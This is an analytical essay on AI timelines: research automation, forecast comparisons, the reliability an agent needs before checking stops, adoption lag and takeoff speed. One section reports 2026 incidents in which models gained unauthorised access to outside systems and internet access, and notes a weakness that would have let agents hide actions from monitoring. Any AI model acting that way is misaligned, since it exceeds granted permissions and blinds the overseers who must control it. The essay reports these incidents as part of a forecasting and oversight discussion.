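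Davidson took METR's assessment as clear evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A modest rise in the ECI had brought a big increase in research labour, so he now considers that stage of the loop much stronger. He reasons that the extra labour roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of chips, which counts against the view that computing power strictly limits progress. But he had always thought a shortage was more likely to appear later, and that could still happen. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it another way, most likely by accepting that research effort produces more progress than people believed.

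Davidson's position seems the most reasonable one on the public evidence. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop then fades. A forecaster can therefore predict much faster progress without predicting that it will keep accelerating, though the two are often confused.

### Adding the loop to a projection

The easiest mistake is to count AI's help twice. Recent doubling times already include whatever speed-up AI provided when companies built the models, so only a further speed-up should change the projection. Someone who starts from a doubling time of about four months and then multiplies the pace by METR's factor of 2 has probably counted much of that speed-up twice.

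Suppose that AI now makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that this rises to 2.5. If the time horizon responds in proportion, which nobody has shown, its doubling time would fall from the 4.2 months used earlier to 2.7. Starting from an 80% horizon of 10 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach one working month in 11 months instead of 17, and one working year in 21 months instead of 32. These are the shortest times such an increase could produce, because the calculation applies the full 2.5 from the first day, whereas a real increase would build up gradually.

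For targets beyond that, the forecast depends on whether m exceeds k after accounting for computing power. The evidence allows either answer, so it is better to give each case its own probability and date. New data could shift those probabilities fairly soon. If Anthropic's index starts growing at well above 1.9 times the old rate while the company's computing power grows as before, the case for a self-sustaining loop becomes much stronger. If the index keeps growing at about its present rate even as Claude leads more of the research, the extra labour is probably running into a limit.

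## Comparing published forecasts and their record

Published dates for AI that can do its own research, or all office work, range from 2027 to 2050. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about the feedback loop, but some exists only because forecasters answered different questions. Comparing two dates requires knowing what event each one refers to, what conditions the forecaster attached, when they made the forecast and what evidence they relied on.

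### One forecaster's numbers

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, he gave several probabilities that look inconsistent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported his estimate as about 10%. Christiano was less exact in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. In lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as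 fast and as easily as they can.

These numbers are consistent when each is read with its condition. The chance that the ability exists within a year is one in three. A takeover also requires that people lose control of the AI. If the chance of that is 50%, the chance of both is about 17%, which agrees with "significantly above 10%" at full speed. The 10% is lower because Christiano expects some precautions. The one in three, which the headline left out, is therefore the relevant figure for forecasting what AI will be able to do.

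Christiano's evidence is partly an analogy with mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power.

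He now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in October 2023, but it is harder to tell how much sooner. The show notes to Patel's earlier interview from that month, also titled *Paul Christiano*, give his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. They don't specify what event those probabilities refer to, so subtracting them from his newer numbers would be meaningless.

### The main forecasts

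The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on it than employ the world's best human team without AI. Lifland and colleagues expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

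OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target, which a company may set for reasons other than thinking it likely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an internal goal in October 2025 and said the company might miss it completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes Patel's forecast that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

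The later dates come mostly from groups. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, and the website Metaculus combines predictions from the public. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave his own median in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), where he discussed timelines with Daniel Kokotajlo.

| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast | Condition | Main evidence |
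|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | the same | the same |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | about 1 in 3 within a year | development does not slow | AI's growing part in AI research, gains in mathematics |
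| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | a target | the company's plans |
| Dwarkesh Patel | late 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 | – | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | – | about 1,900 people's predictions |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 | – | doubts about a feedback loop in software alone |
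| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 | it arrives before 2100 | the panel's judgement |

*A dash means that the forecaster gave no condition or evidence with the date.*

The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that this kind of AI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that is 80%. The panel therefore in effect gives a 40% chance by 2050, half of 80%, and would give a 50% chance only by a later date. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

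The condition on the November forecasts has the opposite effect, making the stated probability higher than the unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AI that can automate white-collar work before 2028 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it. The unconditional chance is 35%. If a survey doesn't mention a pause, respondents have to make this adjustment themselves, and some probably don't.

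### Definitions and real disagreement

Comparing one group's forecasts for different milestones gives an idea of how much definitions matter. In July 2026, Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and the first general AI system for October 2032, about four years later.

The wording of a survey question can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has a median of 2042 for human-level AI. In its 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 among respondents asked when every occupation could be fully automated. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap can hardly reflect different beliefs about AI. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French nonprofit SaferAI, makes a related complaint about the term AGI, or artificial general intelligence,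 in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He thinks the term was useful when AI could only play games like chess, but means less now that systems are already fairly general.

Different definitions can't explain the widest gap in the table, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is close to the AI Futures Project's milestone of AI that can automate all white-collar work. If anything, the institute's is slightly easier, since AI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, not the top experts. Yet the forecast dates are more than 20 years apart. The institute's survey is about six months older and predates METR's assessment. Mowshowitz reports that Eli Lifland responded to that assessment by moving his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. If the panel reacted as strongly as Lifland, its median would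 fall to around 2047. That would still leave a gap of two decades, mostly because the forecasters disagree about what will happen.

Erdil and Kokotajlo identified the main point of disagreement when they discussed nearly the same event, an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance and Kokotajlo over 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably speed up a lot. He thinks present weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, would disappear along the way. Erdil doubts that better AI can keep finding large improvements with a fixed pool of chips and little new data from the real world. He thinks the evidence is too weak to consider such a large feedback loop likely.

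In Kokotajlo's view, definitions hardly matter, because an automated researcher would soon produce AI that can do everything else, and all the milestones would fall within a year or two of each other. Erdil thinks AI could automate much of its own research and still be years away from running a law firm. Two people can therefore give the same date for the first milestone and dates decades apart for the last.

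Naam, another sceptic, cites evidence from inside the laboratories, where agents manage much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. The magazine Mother Jones lists further reasons from critics who take AI's risks seriously but doubt a runaway explosion. They argue that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue, and that being better at AI research may not be enough to make AI dangerous in other ways. These arguments support later dates in general but not a specific date, so a sceptic who accepts all of them could still choose 2032 or 2060.

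### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. When it published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was already 2028. His colleagues' medians were later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. Many readers still took the title as the team's prediction. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, which newspapers reported as a reprieve for humanity.

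Kokotajlo and colleagues report that by April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates slightly earlier again. A much larger revision followed in November.

The December and November revisions both depended heavily on how much AI speeds up research. In December, the team moved its dates back largely because it expected a smaller speedup before full automation. In November, METR's numbers implied that AI was already making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later. If METR's estimate turns out too high, much of the November revision should be reversed.

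METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's update, but it covers only one company, Anthropic. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Anthropic may be ahead, or something particular to it, such as a change in training, may have raised its scores. Either way, OpenAI's result is a reason to update less than the AI Futures Project did.

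The alarmed forecasts published in the same month are not independent, because the forecasters know each other and read the same report. Ajeya Cotra, who also warned in November that some evidence naively pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year, works at METR and is married to Christiano. The forecasts may still be right, but three that changed because of one report count as roughly one piece of evidence. Mowshowitz's forecast is a useful comparison because he says he had made most of his changes before the report appeared. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under.

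### How earlier forecasts turned out

Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 by extrapolating from the best model in January, which had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which gives just under 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster recent trend continued. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

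Cotra's March revision of her January forecast may have gone too far. If the week-long tasks reported for public models in November imply a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that matches the 80th percentile of her January forecast and is well under half of her March guess. Unreleased models may do better, but the January forecast no longer looks as bad as it did in March.

Cotra's range was still too narrow. If METR's errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 puts the 80th percentile at about three times the 20th, compared with 2.7 times in her forecast. Measurement error alone could therefore account for her whole range, leaving no room for uncertainty about progress. She could not have known in January how noisy the measurements would become, but anyone forecasting a published number has to allow for measurement error as well as changes in the models.

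The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted METR's 80% horizon, and models nearly reached the predicted level within weeks. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and found progress at about 65–75% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would come between November 2028 and May 2029. The November finding that research was running five months ahead doesn't contradict this grade, because it concerns only how much AI speeds up research. The scenario is much too optimistic about the length of real tasks AI can complete. Naam calculates that its 80% horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and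 114 times as long as Google's.

Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" moved later even as benchmark scores rose, and the rise sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The question requires one system to pass a fixed set of tests, including an old Atari game. An AI company has little reason to enter its best model for all of them, so the date can move later without any evidence that AI systems are less capable than expected.

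These errors all reflect too much confidence in one rate of progress, but their direction varies with the question. Cotra and the panel underestimated progress on a benchmark, while *AI 2027* and Metaculus predicted broader changes too early. According to Mowshowitz, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his team, had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that occurred in 2026.

The panel's horizon forecast was too low, but its median of 2050 for general automation could still be right if AI systems improve faster on benchmarks than at ordinary work. A good record on short-range questions is also weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. Astral Codex Ten calls Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following years. That is impressive, though the blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, and the essay stopped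 before the point where AI takes over its own research.

### What the end of 2027 can settle

Several published predictions will soon be testable. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt made this prediction more precise and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects AI to match the best human experts in almost every field by about the end of 2027, according to The Free Press Journal's *All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable*. He stresses that this is his personal forecast, and that replacing physical labour would take longer because companies would need to build billions of robots. By contrast, the blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year AI will not have fully automated AI research or be meaningfully improving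 itself.

The result will be less decisive if no intelligence explosion happens. Suppose one forecaster gives an explosion in 2027 a 50% chance and another gives it 5%, which is within the roughly 3.5–7% a year implied by Erdil's 10–20% over three years. An explosion that year would favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1, but its absence would favour the second by only 0.95 to 0.5, or about 2 to 1. Someone who started out undecided between them should then put about 66% on the slower view. Even that small update would be unjustified if companies or governments paused development in the meantime.

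Predictions about ordinary progress could show sooner which side is right, but only where the two sides disagree. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year, would presumably expect the same, so Erdil could be right about both without showing that his timeline is better.

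## Estimating the delay between ability and handover of work

Most of these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. People may keep doing the work themselves, or checking it, long after an AI could do it unsupervised, and the length of this adoption lag is uncertain too. Part of what looks like a lag is a lack of reliability, since a company has good reason to keep checking an agent with a 50% success rate. To tell when the lag begins, a forecaster has to estimate how reliable an agent must be before checking its work is no longer worthwhile.

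### When it pays to stop checking

Suppose that checking a finished task costs c and catches every failure, and that a failure nobody catches costs L. An agent with success rate p fails a share 1 − p of the time, so leaving its work unchecked costs (1 − p)L per task on average. Checking costs c every time. It pays to stop checking when (1 − p)L is smaller than c, or

p > 1 − c/L

If an employee paid $100 an hour takes half an hour to check the agent's work, each check costs $50. If an uncaught mistake costs $500, the company should stop checking only when the agent succeeds more than 90% of the time. If a mistake costs $50,000, the agent must succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

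METR's success curve gives a rough idea of how long a company would wait for that reliability after an agent's 50% horizon reaches the length of the task.

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Success rate needed | Doublings of the horizon | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | 0 | none |
| $500 | 90% | 3.7 | 15 months |
| $5,000 | 99% | 7.7 | 32 months |
| $50,000 | 99.9% | 11.5 | 48 months |

*Assumes a $50 check, a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 4.2 months.*

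Beyond 90%, each tenfold rise in the loss from a mistake adds about 16 months to the wait. The lower rows extrapolate the curve well past the success rates that METR can measure, so they show how fast the wait grows but shouldn't serve as forecasts. The waits would be longer if real work resembles OpenAI's internal tasks, where the estimated 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months.

The more steps a project has, the more reliable an agent must be at each step to complete it. In a ten-step project where any failed step ruins the project and failures are independent, an agent needs a success rate of about 99% per step to reach 90% overall, and 99.99% per step to reach 99.9% overall.

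Real checks also miss some failures. A check that catches only half of them is worth half as much, so for the $500 mistake, checking stops being worth its cost at 80% instead of 90%. A company with poor reviewers therefore has a financial reason to stop reviewing early, even though more mistakes will reach its customers.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result with more or less effort. Because the expected benefit changes linearly with the share of work delegated, the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A tiny improvement in the AI, or in the employee's skill at spotting errors, can therefore switch the best choice from one to the other.

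In the main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the employee 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the employer, so unchecked delegation loses them 1.4 and 2.6 units on average. An employee who would spend 2 units of effort on the task gains by handing it over. The employer bears only 30% of that effort, so it saves 0.6 units and loses overall. The model's values are invented, but the conflict it describes seems realistic. When the person delegating doesn't bear the losses from failure, work can pass to AI too early, which makes the adoption lag negative.

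### What automatic checking changes

Cheaper human checking lowers c, which raises the success rate at which a company should stop checking. If a check costs $5 instead of $50, the company should keep checking the $500 task until the agent reaches 99%. Automatic checking has the opposite effect when it comes before the human check. If software catches 80% of failures at almost no cost, only a fifth reach the human reviewer, and the condition becomes p > 1 − c/(0.2L). The agent then needs only a 50% success rate for the $500 task and 99.5% for the $50,000 task. On METR's curve, the second change shortens the wait by about 11 months. Someone still has to redo the work that the software rejects.

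*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about financial reports. An automatic verifier scores each answer, and the AI has a limited number of attempts. The system releases the first answer that scores above a threshold and passes the task to an expert if none does. Experts' judgements of earlier answers determine the threshold and the number of attempts. As these judgements accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to about 24%, while about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

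If checking an answer costs $50, a 1.2% error rate is low enough to skip the check when a mistake costs less than about $4,200. But experts still had to handle three-quarters of the questions. Financial reports also suit this method because each question has a definite answer.

Automatic oversight also costs money. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. That costs little compared with an engineer's time. But this monitoring looks for break-ins, data theft and similar behaviour, so a company would still need another check for ordinary mistakes.

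### Other reasons for delay

Even when an agent is reliable enough for a job, a company still has to verify it. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter article about METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, argues that a record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. They have a good statistical reason for caution. After n checked tasks without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. About 30 flawless tasks are enough to establish a 90% success rate, but 99.9% takes about 3,000. At $50 a check and ten checks a day, 3,000 checks would cost $150,000 and take more than a working year, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model.

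Unclear liability makes the cost of failure hard to estimate. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, its developer, the company using it and the employee who gave the instruction may all deny responsibility. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under this rule, customers would bear less of the cost and might hand over work sooner, but developers would have more reason to restrict what their agents can do.

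Regulation can keep a person involved however good the agent is, as when a doctor must sign a prescription. Companies also have to reorganise, because an agent that prepares an insurance claim in four minutes saves little time if a committee approves claims once a week. The agent may also lack access to the customer's records because they are in an old system or privacy rules protect them.

AI could shorten some of these delays. Agents can write software to connect old databases, draft new procedures and build tests. Because many copies can run at once, 3,000 trials might take a day instead of a year, if someone can judge the results that quickly. New companies can organise around agents from the start and avoid much of the disruption. AI probably can't do much to speed up courts, legislatures or licensing boards.

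For the $500 task, a forecaster might allow 15 months for the agent to become reliable, one month for trials and six months for reorganising. Handover would then come 22 months after the 50% horizon reaches the task's length, but only the last seven months are adoption lag. The six-month figure is a guess, and the available surveys do little to improve it.

### How far companies have adopted AI

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, based on the same Census Bureau survey question. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will pass 50% in early 2031. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it will pass 50% in late 2029. Both dates are for any use of AI, including use where a person checks every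 result.

The wording of the survey question affects the answer more than eight months of growth did. An older version asked whether firms had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used those answers to estimate in November 2025 that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI was only 11% and had recently fallen. The article also cites research by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues, who found that 12.1% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. On METR's trend since 2023, time horizons would have grown about sevenfold in that year, so the number of users evidently doesn't grow as fast as the models improve.

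Use is more common among large firms and in surveys of managers, but it is often shallow. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *High hopes* (Klement, 2026) summarises a survey of more than 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of companies used AI but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. The executives reported productivity gains of about 0.3% over three years and expected 1.4% over the next three.

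Among small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their main operations. Owners who join such a programme are probably keener on new methods than most, so full integration may be even less common among other small businesses.

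In software development, the delay can persist even after people adopt AI tools. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At those rates, developers produce more than twice as much code for each release. Some of the extra code may improve the product, but the most likely explanation is that people still need time to review and test code and decide what to release. If so, an agent that writes code faster will lengthen the queue for review, which companies can shorten only by changing how they review code.

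None of these surveys measures how much work companies let AI do without review. Logs from coding agents come closer, because they record approvals and interruptions, but they cover software development, the occupation that has handed the most work to AI. A forecaster could learn more by asking the same companies every six months what share of their agents' finished work nobody checks.

### Self-driving cars

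Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a long delay between a demonstration and unsupervised use. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both forecasts were wrong. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open rides without a safety driver to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

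Waymo's service grew quickly once it had spread to larger cities. The company reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state after a sluggish summer. The cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so removing the driver had not made the service efficient.

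The checking rule explains much of the 15-year delay. Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour, the car averages 15 miles an hour, and a serious crash costs $10 million. Supervision then costs $2 a mile, so removing the driver saves money only if the driver would have prevented fewer than one serious crash per five million miles. A company needs about 15 million miles without such a crash to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take four years to cover that distance, and a major software change could mean starting again.

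Software agents face this problem in only some of their work. People can check a draft contract before anyone signs it and can usually reverse a change to a program, whereas a driver has a second or less to prevent a crash. Developers can also test thousands of copies of an agent at once and deliver a new version without building any vehicles. Fifteen years is therefore a poor estimate for most office work, but it is more relevant to agents that control power stations or move large sums of money, where mistakes are expensive and hard to undo.

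Brin and Musk knew self-driving technology well, but their forecasts were years too early because success on ordinary roads revealed little about how the cars would handle rare situations. Benchmarks of typical tasks have the same weakness. But driving is a single job that requires very high reliability, while office work includes millions of tasks that require different levels of it, so handover can begin with tasks where mistakes do little harm.

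Regulators have also withdrawn permission for driverless cars. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept operating, so Cruise's failure didn't end driverless service across the industry.

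### Autonomy withdrawn in 2026

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, mostly during tests of their hacking abilities. These agents acted with more autonomy than anyone had granted them, so a forecaster can't treat permissions as an upper limit on what agents do.

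The checking rule assumes that a check catches every failure, and the incidents weaken that assumption too. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An agent that can hide its actions needs closer supervision than its success rate suggests.

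OpenAI responded with two pauses. In August, it announced that it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September, it found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it stopped training and testing its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the length of the pause at 11 days. In late September, OpenAI also shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, but by December AISI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

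The 11-day pause in September hardly affected the pace of progress, since it lasted less than a tenth of the 4.2-month doubling time. The new restrictions may matter more for autonomy, because OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models practise on stored copies of web pages instead. They can still learn to search for information, but OpenAI has withdrawn a permission it previously gave them. The company calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

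Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident caused the decision, and that the company will extend the delay if its safety work hasn't progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its staff's use of one. Smaller research projects continue.

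A six-week delay is about a third of the time horizon's doubling time. If later models were also delayed by the full six weeks, Anthropic's time horizon on any given date would be about a fifth shorter. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors didn't seem alarmed, but one day's price is weak evidence so soon after the company's stock market debut on 19 November.

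A waiting period could have a larger effect because it would apply to every new generation. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. If a generation takes six months and that wait delays all work on the next one, each generation would take eight or nine months, and a doubling time of 4.2 months would become 5.6 to 6.3 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. The effect would grow as AI did more of the research.

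Watchdogs have urged the AI industry to slow down for years, according to WPXI. In September, Amodei also called for a slower pace. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments negotiate with rivals such as China. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the leading companies needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists obstacles including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump. The evaluators have since arrived, but Mowshowitz finds that the companies aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

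On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, starting with whether people can still reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits this measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*). That is a serious drawback for limiting autonomy, because much of the recent growth in time horizons came from reasoning models.

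OpenAI's plan relies on agreement among companies and doesn't specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Amodei instead wants government agencies or licensed testers to be able to block training and deployment. Both plans were still proposals at the start of December 2026, and neither includes a complete halt. OpenAI was training its most advanced models again, and Anthropic's next pretraining run was due in January. A forecast that is void if a law or an agreement among developers stops training for over three months would therefore still stand. But a forecaster should now give such a stop a higher probability than in early 2026, when no leading developer had paused.

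## Judging whether the change would be gradual or abrupt

A long adoption lag doesn't guarantee a gradual change. If every company waited five years and then handed its work to AI in the same month, the change would be late but sudden. To judge abruptness, a forecaster needs to estimate how long the transition takes, from when AI does 10% of a given set of tasks without step-by-step supervision to when it does 90%.

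The transition is abrupt for an institution if most of it happens before the institution can respond. Five years is plenty for an evaluator who tests a new model in a few weeks, but barely enough for a university whose degrees take four years. A change can be abrupt even if it has no sudden jumps. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on work by Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though no point is much higher than the points next to it.

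### Two established measures

People who study advanced AI call the speed of this change "takeoff speed". Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that takeoff would probably be slow, and AI Impacts quotes his test for this. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year doubling takes more than 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean faster economic growth than any in living memory.

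AI could improve steadily and still fail this test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the part of the economy driven by AI starts out tiny, so it may hardly affect total output until just before it dominates. A comment under it calculates the borderline case, assuming AI can fully substitute for people, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to 100%, which doubles world output once ordinary growth is included, so the change barely counts as slow.

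If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output is half of human output. World output will have grown by well under 100% in the previous four years, so the change counts as fast. It would also count as fast if AI output grew at the same rate as the revenue of the leading AI companies, which by Todd's calculation more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. But revenue is a poor measure of output, and its growth will probably slow long before AI output matches human output.

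*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) instead measures ability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish within a year if they prioritised the work. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson chose 20% as the starting point because a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

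Davidson then estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the tasks to being able to do all of them. His best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) in training, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seems plausible to him. If effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, the increase takes eight years. Modeling investment more carefully raises that to 12 years, and letting AI speed up the research and the economy cuts it to five. When he ran the model many times with different inputs, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5.

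Davidson assumed that algorithms improved about twofold a year, which now looks too slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of threefold or more. Using threefold in the simplest version of the calculation shortens eight years to about six.

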